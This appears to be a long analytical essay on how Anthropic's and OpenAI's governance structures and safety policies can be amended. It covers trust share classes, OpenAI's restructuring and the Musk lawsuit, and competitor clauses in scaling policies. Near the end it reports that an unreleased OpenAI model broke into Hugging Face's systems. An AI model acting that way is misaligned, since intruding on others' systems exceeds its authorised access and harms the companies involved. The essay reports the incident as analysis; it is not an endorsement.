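These plans show that Anthropic foresaw that both special shares could end, but they are weaker evidence that it expected Class T to end. Lawyers preparing a prospectus describe remote possibilities as well as likely ones, partly because investors can sue over misleading omissions. Anthropic also set a condition for ending Class F but no expiry date for Class T, which suggests that it planned for the Trust to outlast the founders' control. Mowshowitz reads the structure the same way and expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

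### Override or ordinary amendment?

No available evidence shows that stockholders used the 2023 override. Anthropic asked them to approve the new structure, but Delaware law requires a stockholder vote for most certificate amendments, even uncontested ones. The trustees kept their board majority, and no report describes them as objecting.

At least one director chosen by the Trust probably went along with the change. One of the Trust's seats was vacant when Anthropic sought stockholder approval in September, so if its other three directors had all voted no, the board would have split three to three at best. Dario Amodei could hardly have used his tie-breaking vote, because he would have been voting on his own control of the company. If he and his sister had recused themselves, the Trust's three directors would have outnumbered the one other director.

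A director isn't a trustee, though, and the trustees' consent isn't documented in the same way. Their consent matters most for the change to the override. Adding Class F needn't alter the Trust's rights, but letting a different group of stockholders overrule the trustees would. Under the procedures Morley and colleagues described, Anthropic would have needed either the trustees' agreement or the stockholder supermajority to make that change. The trustees probably agreed, since a forced change would have been awkward to explain to new investors. They may have done so partly because they knew stockholders could act without them.

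The Trust kept its formal power over the board, but its position relative to the founders weakened. Before the offering, trustees who fell out with the founders could hope for support from preferred investors, who had their own director and votes. Now the founders can pass or block any ordinary stockholder vote without those investors. The fallback provisions cover the possibility that the Trust disappears, but they don't cause it to. Whether Anthropic also made the Trust easier to overrule depends on the missing threshold.

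### Founder stewardship and concentrated control

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It argues that a company trying to develop dangerous technology responsibly will sometimes have to turn down profit, and it warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Its examples include limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not building image and video generators. Ordinary stockholders might have objected to either decision. But Anthropic chose these examples for a document meant to sell its shares, and focusing on text and code may simply have been good business.

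The founders can also point out that they were still united five years after founding Anthropic, as Ya Libnan notes. Ya Libnan also notes that the LLC spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated it in Elon Musk. Four founders can outvote the chief executive on Class F if they think he is making a serious mistake.

Investors object first to their own lack of influence. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Ya Libnan cites Meta, whose founder also controls its votes, as a warning. Meta resisted activist stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Those stockholders were pressing for caution, so the example concerns more than investors' returns. Protecting founders from market pressure can also let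 them ignore investors who are right about a danger.

The financial evidence is inconclusive. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980 technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with especially promising companies may be better able to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns. High returns also don't show that a company has served the public.

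Popular AI raises a broader concern that a small group's judgments about safety, access and acceptable use could shape Anthropic's Claude models for years. Some details reinforce this concern. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities, so donating stock doesn't always transfer the votes. KSL adds that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, exempt from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust's power therefore made it easier to give a founder a role in choosing directors, even though the Trust is a safeguard independent of the founders.

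The argument for stewardship is strongest when applied to public investors, who may care only about returns. It is a much weaker reason to let the founders overrule the Trust, whose members have no financial stake to distort their judgment. The founders could still argue that the trustees might be wrong or lack the necessary expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its members in October included a former Federal Reserve chairman, a national security specialist, a global health executive and a physicist. Founders who know more about AI might reasonably want a way to correct them. But the founders would be judging a dispute to which they were a party, and each would hold roughly $20 billion of stock before any donations.

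### What 2026 can show about 2023

The rewrite alone is weak evidence of what the founders expected three years earlier. Companies ordinarily replace their certificates when they go public, and founders often ask for extra votes then. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who had intended the whole 2023 arrangement to last could easily have made the same changes.

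The same people wrote both arrangements, so comparing them is more useful than comparing founders with their distant successors. But in between, Anthropic had grown from a young company still trying out its Trust into one with an expected value of $1.5 trillion. Its published reasons for flexibility in 2023 were about correcting an untested design. They did not include giving the founders a permanent majority of the votes, and it would be hindsight to interpret the word "experiment" as anticipating Class F. In November 2026, Frazier (2026) and his guest, Roberto Tallarita, were still discussing the company's governance as an experiment in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

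Anthropic left the Trust's board majority alone in 2026, which is better evidence of whether the founders expected revision. Founders who had always planned to weaken the Trust would have had a good opportunity then, because lawyers were already redrafting the share structure and investors were eager to buy. If founders who expected to loosen the Trust would have left its board majority alone half the time, and founders who meant it to last would have done so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. That lowers the estimated probability that they expected revision from 45% to 34%.

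If the new override is also much easier to use than the old one, the evidence could point the other way. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the two facts together would raise the estimate from 45% to 55%. These inputs are guesses, like the earlier ones, but they show how much depends on the vote that founders and employees would need. The Trust would be fairly secure if the override required 90% of the employees' votes, but with a bare majority it would depend on the continued support of four founders and half the staff.

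## The OpenAI board's power to restructure

OpenAI's founders did not need an override clause, because the directors who guarded the mission could also rewrite it. The nonprofit had no stockholders and no separate guardian like Anthropic's Trust. Most of the directors' freedom came from Delaware's default rules, so the founding documents are weak evidence of whether anyone expected revision. But lawsuits have made the founders' private messages public, which has not happened in Anthropic's case.

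### What the directors could do alone

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation on December 8, 2015. The full text is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general. OpenAI's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If OpenAI dissolved, anything left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to the government.

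None of the certificate's eight articles covers amendment. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of all the directors could therefore change any of them, including the purpose. The bylaws of January 2016 made the directors the nonprofit's only members and let only members amend the bylaws. (The certificate had ruled out members altogether, but since the members and directors were the same people, the conflict made little practical difference.)

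OpenAI's board needed few votes to amend the certificate or the bylaws. A majority of the directors made a quorum, and a majority of those present could act. On a full board of seven, four directors could amend the certificate and three could amend the bylaws. In August 2017 OpenAI listed only three directors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Christopher Clark. Any two of them could have amended either document or removed the third from the board.

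The directors could create and control subsidiaries without amending anything, because the bylaws gave the nonprofit "powers to the full extent allowed by law". They could also sell the nonprofit's assets or dissolve it, subject to charity law.

The directors used at least some of these powers early. The 2016 bylaws limited the board to seven directors, but by March 2019 it had eight, so the directors had presumably amended the bylaws. They also reworded the certificate's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which a group opposed to OpenAI's restructuring sent to the attorneys general in April 2025, quotes the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Those words aren't in the 2015 version, which included a commitment to open-source technology "when applicable" and so already let the directors decide when the commitment applied.

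### The Charter and the 2019 partnership

OpenAI's 2018 Charter has no amendment clause and no procedure for interpreting its terms. Since it is a published policy, the company could revise it at will. OpenAI called it "the strategy we've refined over the past two years", which makes it sound open to revision, but also wrote that it would guide the company throughout the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

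In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Readers therefore had notice that OpenAI would become less open, but not that its legal form would change.

A year later OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) came close to reserving a general right to revise: "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The company also hoped the structure would last until the mission was complete, and wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world changed. So it foresaw changes to the structure and separated them from changes to the mission, but it didn't explain who would decide which kind a given change was.

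The partnership terms did restrict some directors. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and directors with a stake couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves it unclear whether a system would qualify if it could do most office work but no physical work. The decision could have been worth billions of dollars, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had rights to its technology that excluded AGI. Without amending any documents, the board could have ended Microsoft's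 access to new systems by declaring that they were AGI, or preserved it by waiting.

### A cap that grew

OpenAI called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. For the first round the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. In 2019 it expected lower multiples in future rounds, and this seems to have happened. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". But in 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change when that post appeared.

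A 20% annual increase doubles a cap in just under four years. Suppose a first-round investment of $10 million eventually pays out $10 billion, or 1,000 times the original amount:

| Annual increases before the payout | Cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | $1.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 5 | 249x | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10 | 619x | $6.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
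| 13 | 1,070x | $10.0 billion | Nothing |

The increase also affects whether an investment ever reaches its cap. A stake worth 50 times its cost and growing by 15% a year would reach a fixed cap of 100x in about five years, but would never reach a cap that started at 100x and grew by 20% a year. If the stake grew by 30% a year, it would reach the fixed cap in less than three years and the rising one in almost nine.

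Investors who might have to wait decades could fairly ask for a cap that rises over time, because a fixed multiple is less generous the longer they wait. A 100x return is 58% a year over ten years but only 17% a year over thirty. But 20% a year is already a good return, so a cap rising at that rate would eventually restrain only spectacular success, which was the outcome it was designed for.

The nonprofit controlled the partnership, so it probably had to consent to the change, but none of these accounts describes a vote. The reported increase is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI expected in 2019 to loosen the caps. The company had publicly predicted that caps would get tighter, and for new investors they did. If it had planned from the start to loosen them, it had little reason to make that prediction, except perhaps to reassure the public. The increase was also in effect only briefly,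 because OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025.

### What the founders wrote to each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails, which come from court filings and OpenAI's blog posts. The record is incomplete because each side in the litigation chose messages that helped it, but many of the emails date from the months when the founders were making these decisions.

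The idea for OpenAI combined charity and business from the start. In May 2015 Altman proposed an AI project to Musk in which the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

On November 20, Altman described a plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." (A C corp is an ordinary US company.) OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form before it existed. The exchange does show this, and it also shows that the founders considered a looser design before filing papers for the stricter one eighteen days later.

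In the same exchange Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws that took effect six weeks later contain no such rule. Either the founders changed their minds or the lawyers left it out, perhaps because the board already controlled everything and the rule seemed unnecessary.

#### Less openness

Early in 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and the others that once they were closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He argued that the "open" in OpenAI meant sharing the benefits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", as Fortune (2024) reported after OpenAI released the email.

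OpenAI told the government something different that year. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes a 2016 filing with the US tax authority that describes regularly sharing research with the public as "central to the mission". In its 2017 California registration, OpenAI likewise said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Willison also compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that in 2018 the company dropped the line about openly sharing its plans.

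This email is the clearest evidence that an OpenAI founder expected a revision from nearly the beginning. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would become less open and explained why, and Musk agreed. But the email is about OpenAI's practice, so it isn't evidence of whether Sutskever expected anyone to change its legal form.

#### A for-profit form

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. In July, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recorded Musk as saying that a nonprofit had definitely been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later, Brockman emailed Musk a plan in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit through the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018. In September, Musk registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. By OpenAI's account, negotiations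 failed because Musk wanted majority ownership and full control.

Musk and OpenAI later disputed the meaning of notes from that autumn. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in September that OpenAI stay an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the longer passage, in which he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that was essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's reading is clearly better. Musk wanted both a company and a nonprofit that would "exist in some form".

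Brockman's private journal is more awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The founders used "b-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. He also wrote in the same entry that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

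Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof of a hidden plan. OpenAI answers that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they formally commit to the nonprofit, and that they never agreed because they thought doing so would be deceptive. That is a natural reading of the line about a lie, but it doesn't explain Brockman's worry that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". On either reading, Brockman neither expected nor wanted OpenAI to remain only a nonprofit.

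But he wasn't certain of it. The same notes rank a public benefit corporation first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third. Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone", and OpenAI spent the next few months trying to raise money as a nonprofit.

The 2015 emails show that Musk and Altman foresaw that they might want a different legal form when they created the nonprofit, but not that they expected to adopt one. By July 2017, Brockman and Musk intended to adopt one. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and its partnership terms in 2019, so at least some of the people behind those documents already expected the structure to change. The 2017 messages are not good evidence about the 2015 certificate, because the founders had discovered in between how much computing power they would need.

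### From the 2024 proposal to the 2025 recapitalization

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more traditional business without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had told staff in September to expect such a change, and the company confirmed it on December 27.

A diagram in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows that, at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the capped-profit business. OpenAI proposed to replace this structure with one in which a new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's stock and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

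Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, before the company published its plan. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state doesn't often intervene at this level, and when it does, the case usually involves nonprofit hospitals. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help with the negotiations.

In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. The company still intended to remove the profit caps. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had "evolved its structure" to pursue an unchanged mission against for-profit competitors. It had drawn the same distinction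 between mission and implementation in 2019.

Critics answered that the new form of control was weaker than the old. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the capped-profit company's operating agreement made the charitable mission its directors' first duty. Directors of the new public benefit corporation would have only the usual duty to balance profit against other interests, including the public benefit, unless its certificate added more. The nonprofit could therefore end up choosing directors who were free to give profit the same weight as the mission.

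The two attorneys general got a partial answer to this. In late October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the deal, and OpenAI completed it on October 28. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority stockholder's powers | Appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
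| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Profits above investors' caps | Went to the nonprofit | No commitment to keep the caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No such right | No such right beyond the powers above |

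The right to more shares is a warrant that pays out only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit, which is supposed to slow the company down when necessary, a financial reason to favor speed. It also says there was no way to tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had published neither the full terms of the warrant nor the details of the old caps. Microsoft's rights now cover AGI too, so the decision about when OpenAI has reached it matters much less.

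The board approved the transaction and used its control of the subsidiaries to reorganize them. The nonprofit gave up day-to-day control, its claim on the largest profits and its authority over AGI, but the mission stated in its purpose clause did not change.

### Who can change the new rules

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N, unrelated to Anthropic's class of the same name. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the nonprofit holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to amend the article of the company's certificate that contains the mission, to create other shares that can elect directors, or to make a change that specifically harms Class N.

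Under the main safety provision, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain cites the same article of the certificate for this rule, so changing it should need the nonprofit's approval too.

| Provision | Who must agree to a change | What the attorneys general receive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's mission | Its board and stockholders, by Delaware's default, and the nonprofit in writing | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
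| The mission-only rule on safety | The same | No separate notice requirement, though removing the rule would undo a commitment to both states |
| The nonprofit's power to appoint directors | The nonprofit, which can also give up its Class N shares | 21 days' notice before it consents to an amendment |
| The safety committee's right to approve company actions | The company and the nonprofit, by amending a contract between them | Material amendments, promptly |
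| The nonprofit's own mission | A majority of its directors, unless its certificate now requires more | No separate notice requirement |

The last row is a smaller loophole than it looks. California's agreement keeps the nonprofit's mission in place only "as of the Recapitalization", so the wording could change later. But the agreement also requires the company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. If the nonprofit reworded its mission, the company would have to make the same change, which would trigger the notice.

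Notice gives an attorney general who dislikes a proposed change three weeks to negotiate or go to court, but no veto. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum by itself, because termination requires both parties' written consent.

Ordinary stockholders cannot override the nonprofit's approval, a stricter rule than the one Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023. Stockholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, they need about 90% of the remaining shares. The nonprofit also appoints the replacements.

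The bigger weakness is that nearly all the nonprofit directors who must approve a change also sit on the company board that proposes it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director by late October, but the two directors it had added that summer joined both boards.

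Kolter's committee seems to use its power. He testified that it had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. The same update found no amendments to the company's certificate since the deal. OpenAI was reportedly planning a public offering for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive it. Anthropic's own offering gave it a reason to replace its whole share structure, which shows why that confirmation matters.

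The Charter still has no amendment clause. Delaware's attorney general required the company to use the Charter's principles, and an attorney in her office called that one of the state's key concessions. One of those principles is a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first. But the company's certificate doesn't include the promise, and California's agreement only requires OpenAI to "publish" the Charter. The company can also move away from the Charter without editing it. In April 2026 it released newer principles which, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Index.vn, replaced many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions for the whole industry. The 2018 text stayed on the website.

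### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations to a charity and then turned the charity into a business. He had given about $38 million according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), or $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. At trial, he claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use the gifts for their charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyer told jurors that they "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk "didn't get his way" and sued only after starting a competitor.

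The trial did not settle whether the founders' emails and public statements created obligations that a board can't remove by amendment. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

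The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. Fortune (2026) adds that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal and that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. The jury did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk's conduct, including attempts to hire its staff for a rival business, should bar him from winning.

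So although OpenAI won, the court did not rule that its board was free to restructure. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes such a verdict as "about timing, not purpose". For this question, the trial is mainly useful for the evidence it produced. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal through it, and Kolter testified under oath about his committee.

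### Was the board ever free?

In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that the directors never had this discretion, because giving up control of the business would contradict the nonprofit's certificate and so be *ultra vires*, or beyond the nonprofit's legal powers. On this view, the missing amendment clause is irrelevant because OpenAI had collected money and built technology as a charity, and both remained tied to the charitable purpose whatever a later board wrote in its bylaws.

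The 2015 documents support much of this. The founders dedicated the nonprofit's property "irrevocably", and even the bylaws' section on grants makes the board's discretion subject to "any charitable trust imposed on such funds". The events of 2025 also support it. If the directors had been free to do as they liked, they could have carried out the December 2024 plan. Instead they spent months negotiating, and the nonprofit kept control of the company's board and received a 26% stake, more than the 9% to 19% that reports in January had implied.

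But charity law ties assets to a purpose, and it doesn't usually require a charity to keep a particular asset or corporate structure. A charity can sell a building if it gets a fair price and uses the money properly. OpenAI's board in effect exchanged the right to profits above the caps for stock, and California accepted this on the condition that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Critics thought control over AGI was different, because no amount of money could buy the public an equivalent safeguard. The attorneys general agreed with them about safety decisions but didn't act on most of their other objections. Because the attorneys general settled, no court ruled on who was right.

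The purpose was also broad enough that the directors could interpret it in 2025 instead of having to amend it. OpenAI exists to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and it argued in its letter to Bonta that it needs investors to have any influence over AGI at all. A charity set up to run a hospital in Wilmington can't easily claim that closing the hospital serves its mission.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that the board could do anything, but not the claim that it could restructure. It also makes the founders' choice of a charity in 2015 evidence that most of them didn't yet expect to convert it to a business. A charity is an awkward form for people who expect to do that, since the state can intervene, and OpenAI's conversion took more than a year of official review. Musk had suggested an easier route before they filed the papers, but they chose the charity anyway. This evidence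 isn't conclusive, because OpenAI needed donors, and donors to a charity could deduct their gifts from their taxes.

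## Safety policies that reserve a right to change

A company can usually change its safety policy much more easily than OpenAI could change its legal structure, because neither stockholders nor an attorney general has to agree. Some companies set out a procedure for changes, but they wrote that procedure themselves and can rewrite it too.

Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on a proposal by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company would say which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, test its models for capabilities beyond those, and pause if its protections were no longer adequate. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, contributed much of the thinking behind the proposal.

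The proposal included an escape clause because METR worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. METR suggested that a company could keep going if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to announce this, so the requirement would discourage them from using the clause, as conditions on escape clauses do in well-designed trade agreements.

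### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. If its models advanced faster than its safety measures, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release, and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

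The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. The company expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. In its announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and wrote that course correction would "almost certainly be necessary". The company therefore said on the first day that it expected to revise the policy, so readers don't have to infer this from the amendment clause. It didn't say that it expected to make the policy weaker.

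The only situation Anthropic described in which it might substantially loosen the rules was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe, where AI could help to stop it. The company would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. A commercial rival with weak safeguards wouldn't have been enough. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that it might move a model to a lower level if defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but it excluded rivals' models as a reason, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

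### A footnote about rivals

A year later, Anthropic changed its position on rivals in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024. In a footnote, the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

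A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that if every developer follows it, nobody stops. If five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only a fifth of the risk.

Anthropic attached a change log to version 2.0 that lists eleven notable changes, including how often it would test its models. The footnote about rivals isn't among them. The log's introduction describes the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a reader who relied on the log would have missed the new exception.

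Anthropic loosened other rules as they began to apply. It completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the testing interval to six months in version 2.0. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 protections, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. It also tightened the policy in places, for example by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

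### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped its promise to pause alone whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The new version also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

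Anthropic blames a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The news site Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

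| Situation | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't yet provide the safeguards a model needs | Restrict the model and pause training of stronger ones | May continue, after explaining why the benefits justify the risks |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its own safeguards | May continue; if comparison with rivals is a major part of the case, the board and the Trust must approve |
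| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | Pause, if safeguards are missing | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause, if safeguards are missing | Match or exceed them, with delays if necessary |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause, if safeguards are missing | Use its best judgment |

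Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Now it has a firm duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. Developers keep their most advanced models secret, so the last row may be the most common situation. (In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.)

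Anthropic made this change under its general power to amend the policy rather than the 2024 footnote. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the footnote's conditions hadn't been met. The general power made those conditions optional, because Anthropic could rewrite the whole policy without meeting them.

The Trust gained some authority in 2026. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval to go ahead when its justification relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, whereas in 2024 it only had to consult the Trust about policy changes. Since April the Trust can also request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The board can remove these powers by amending the policy, and it still only has to consult the Trust to do so. The Trust's best protection against this is its right to elect most of the board.

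Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some critics now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but not to let it interfere much with its business. Critics also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the requirement for board approval was public. But it had also described its level 3 commitments in 2023 as "difficult, binding constraints" and predicted incremental updates. The critics are right that removing the central promise went much further than Anthropic had led readers to expect, though the change doesn't show that the original promise was insincere.

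### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's approach to AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

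OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in two ways. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could act on a prediction that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also promised to stay safer than the rival, which Anthropic didn't do. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, they couldn't take turns undercutting each other, because the safer one would have to stay safer. But the least careful company would still set the minimum for everyone. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and keep that promise, although it would also have to show that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

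OpenAI is now replacing its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026, when its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

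A company that rewrites its rules just as they start to constrain it deserves some suspicion. But OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it described the rewrite as part of a general tightening of standards. The new text will show whether OpenAI kept the competitor clause.

### What each kind of clause suggests

A general right to amend lets a company change its policy in any direction for any reason. A competitor clause releases the company from a rule if a rival behaves in a certain way. A duty to publish reasons makes a change harder to hide but doesn't release the company from any rule.

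| Policy | General right to amend | Release conditional on competitors | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
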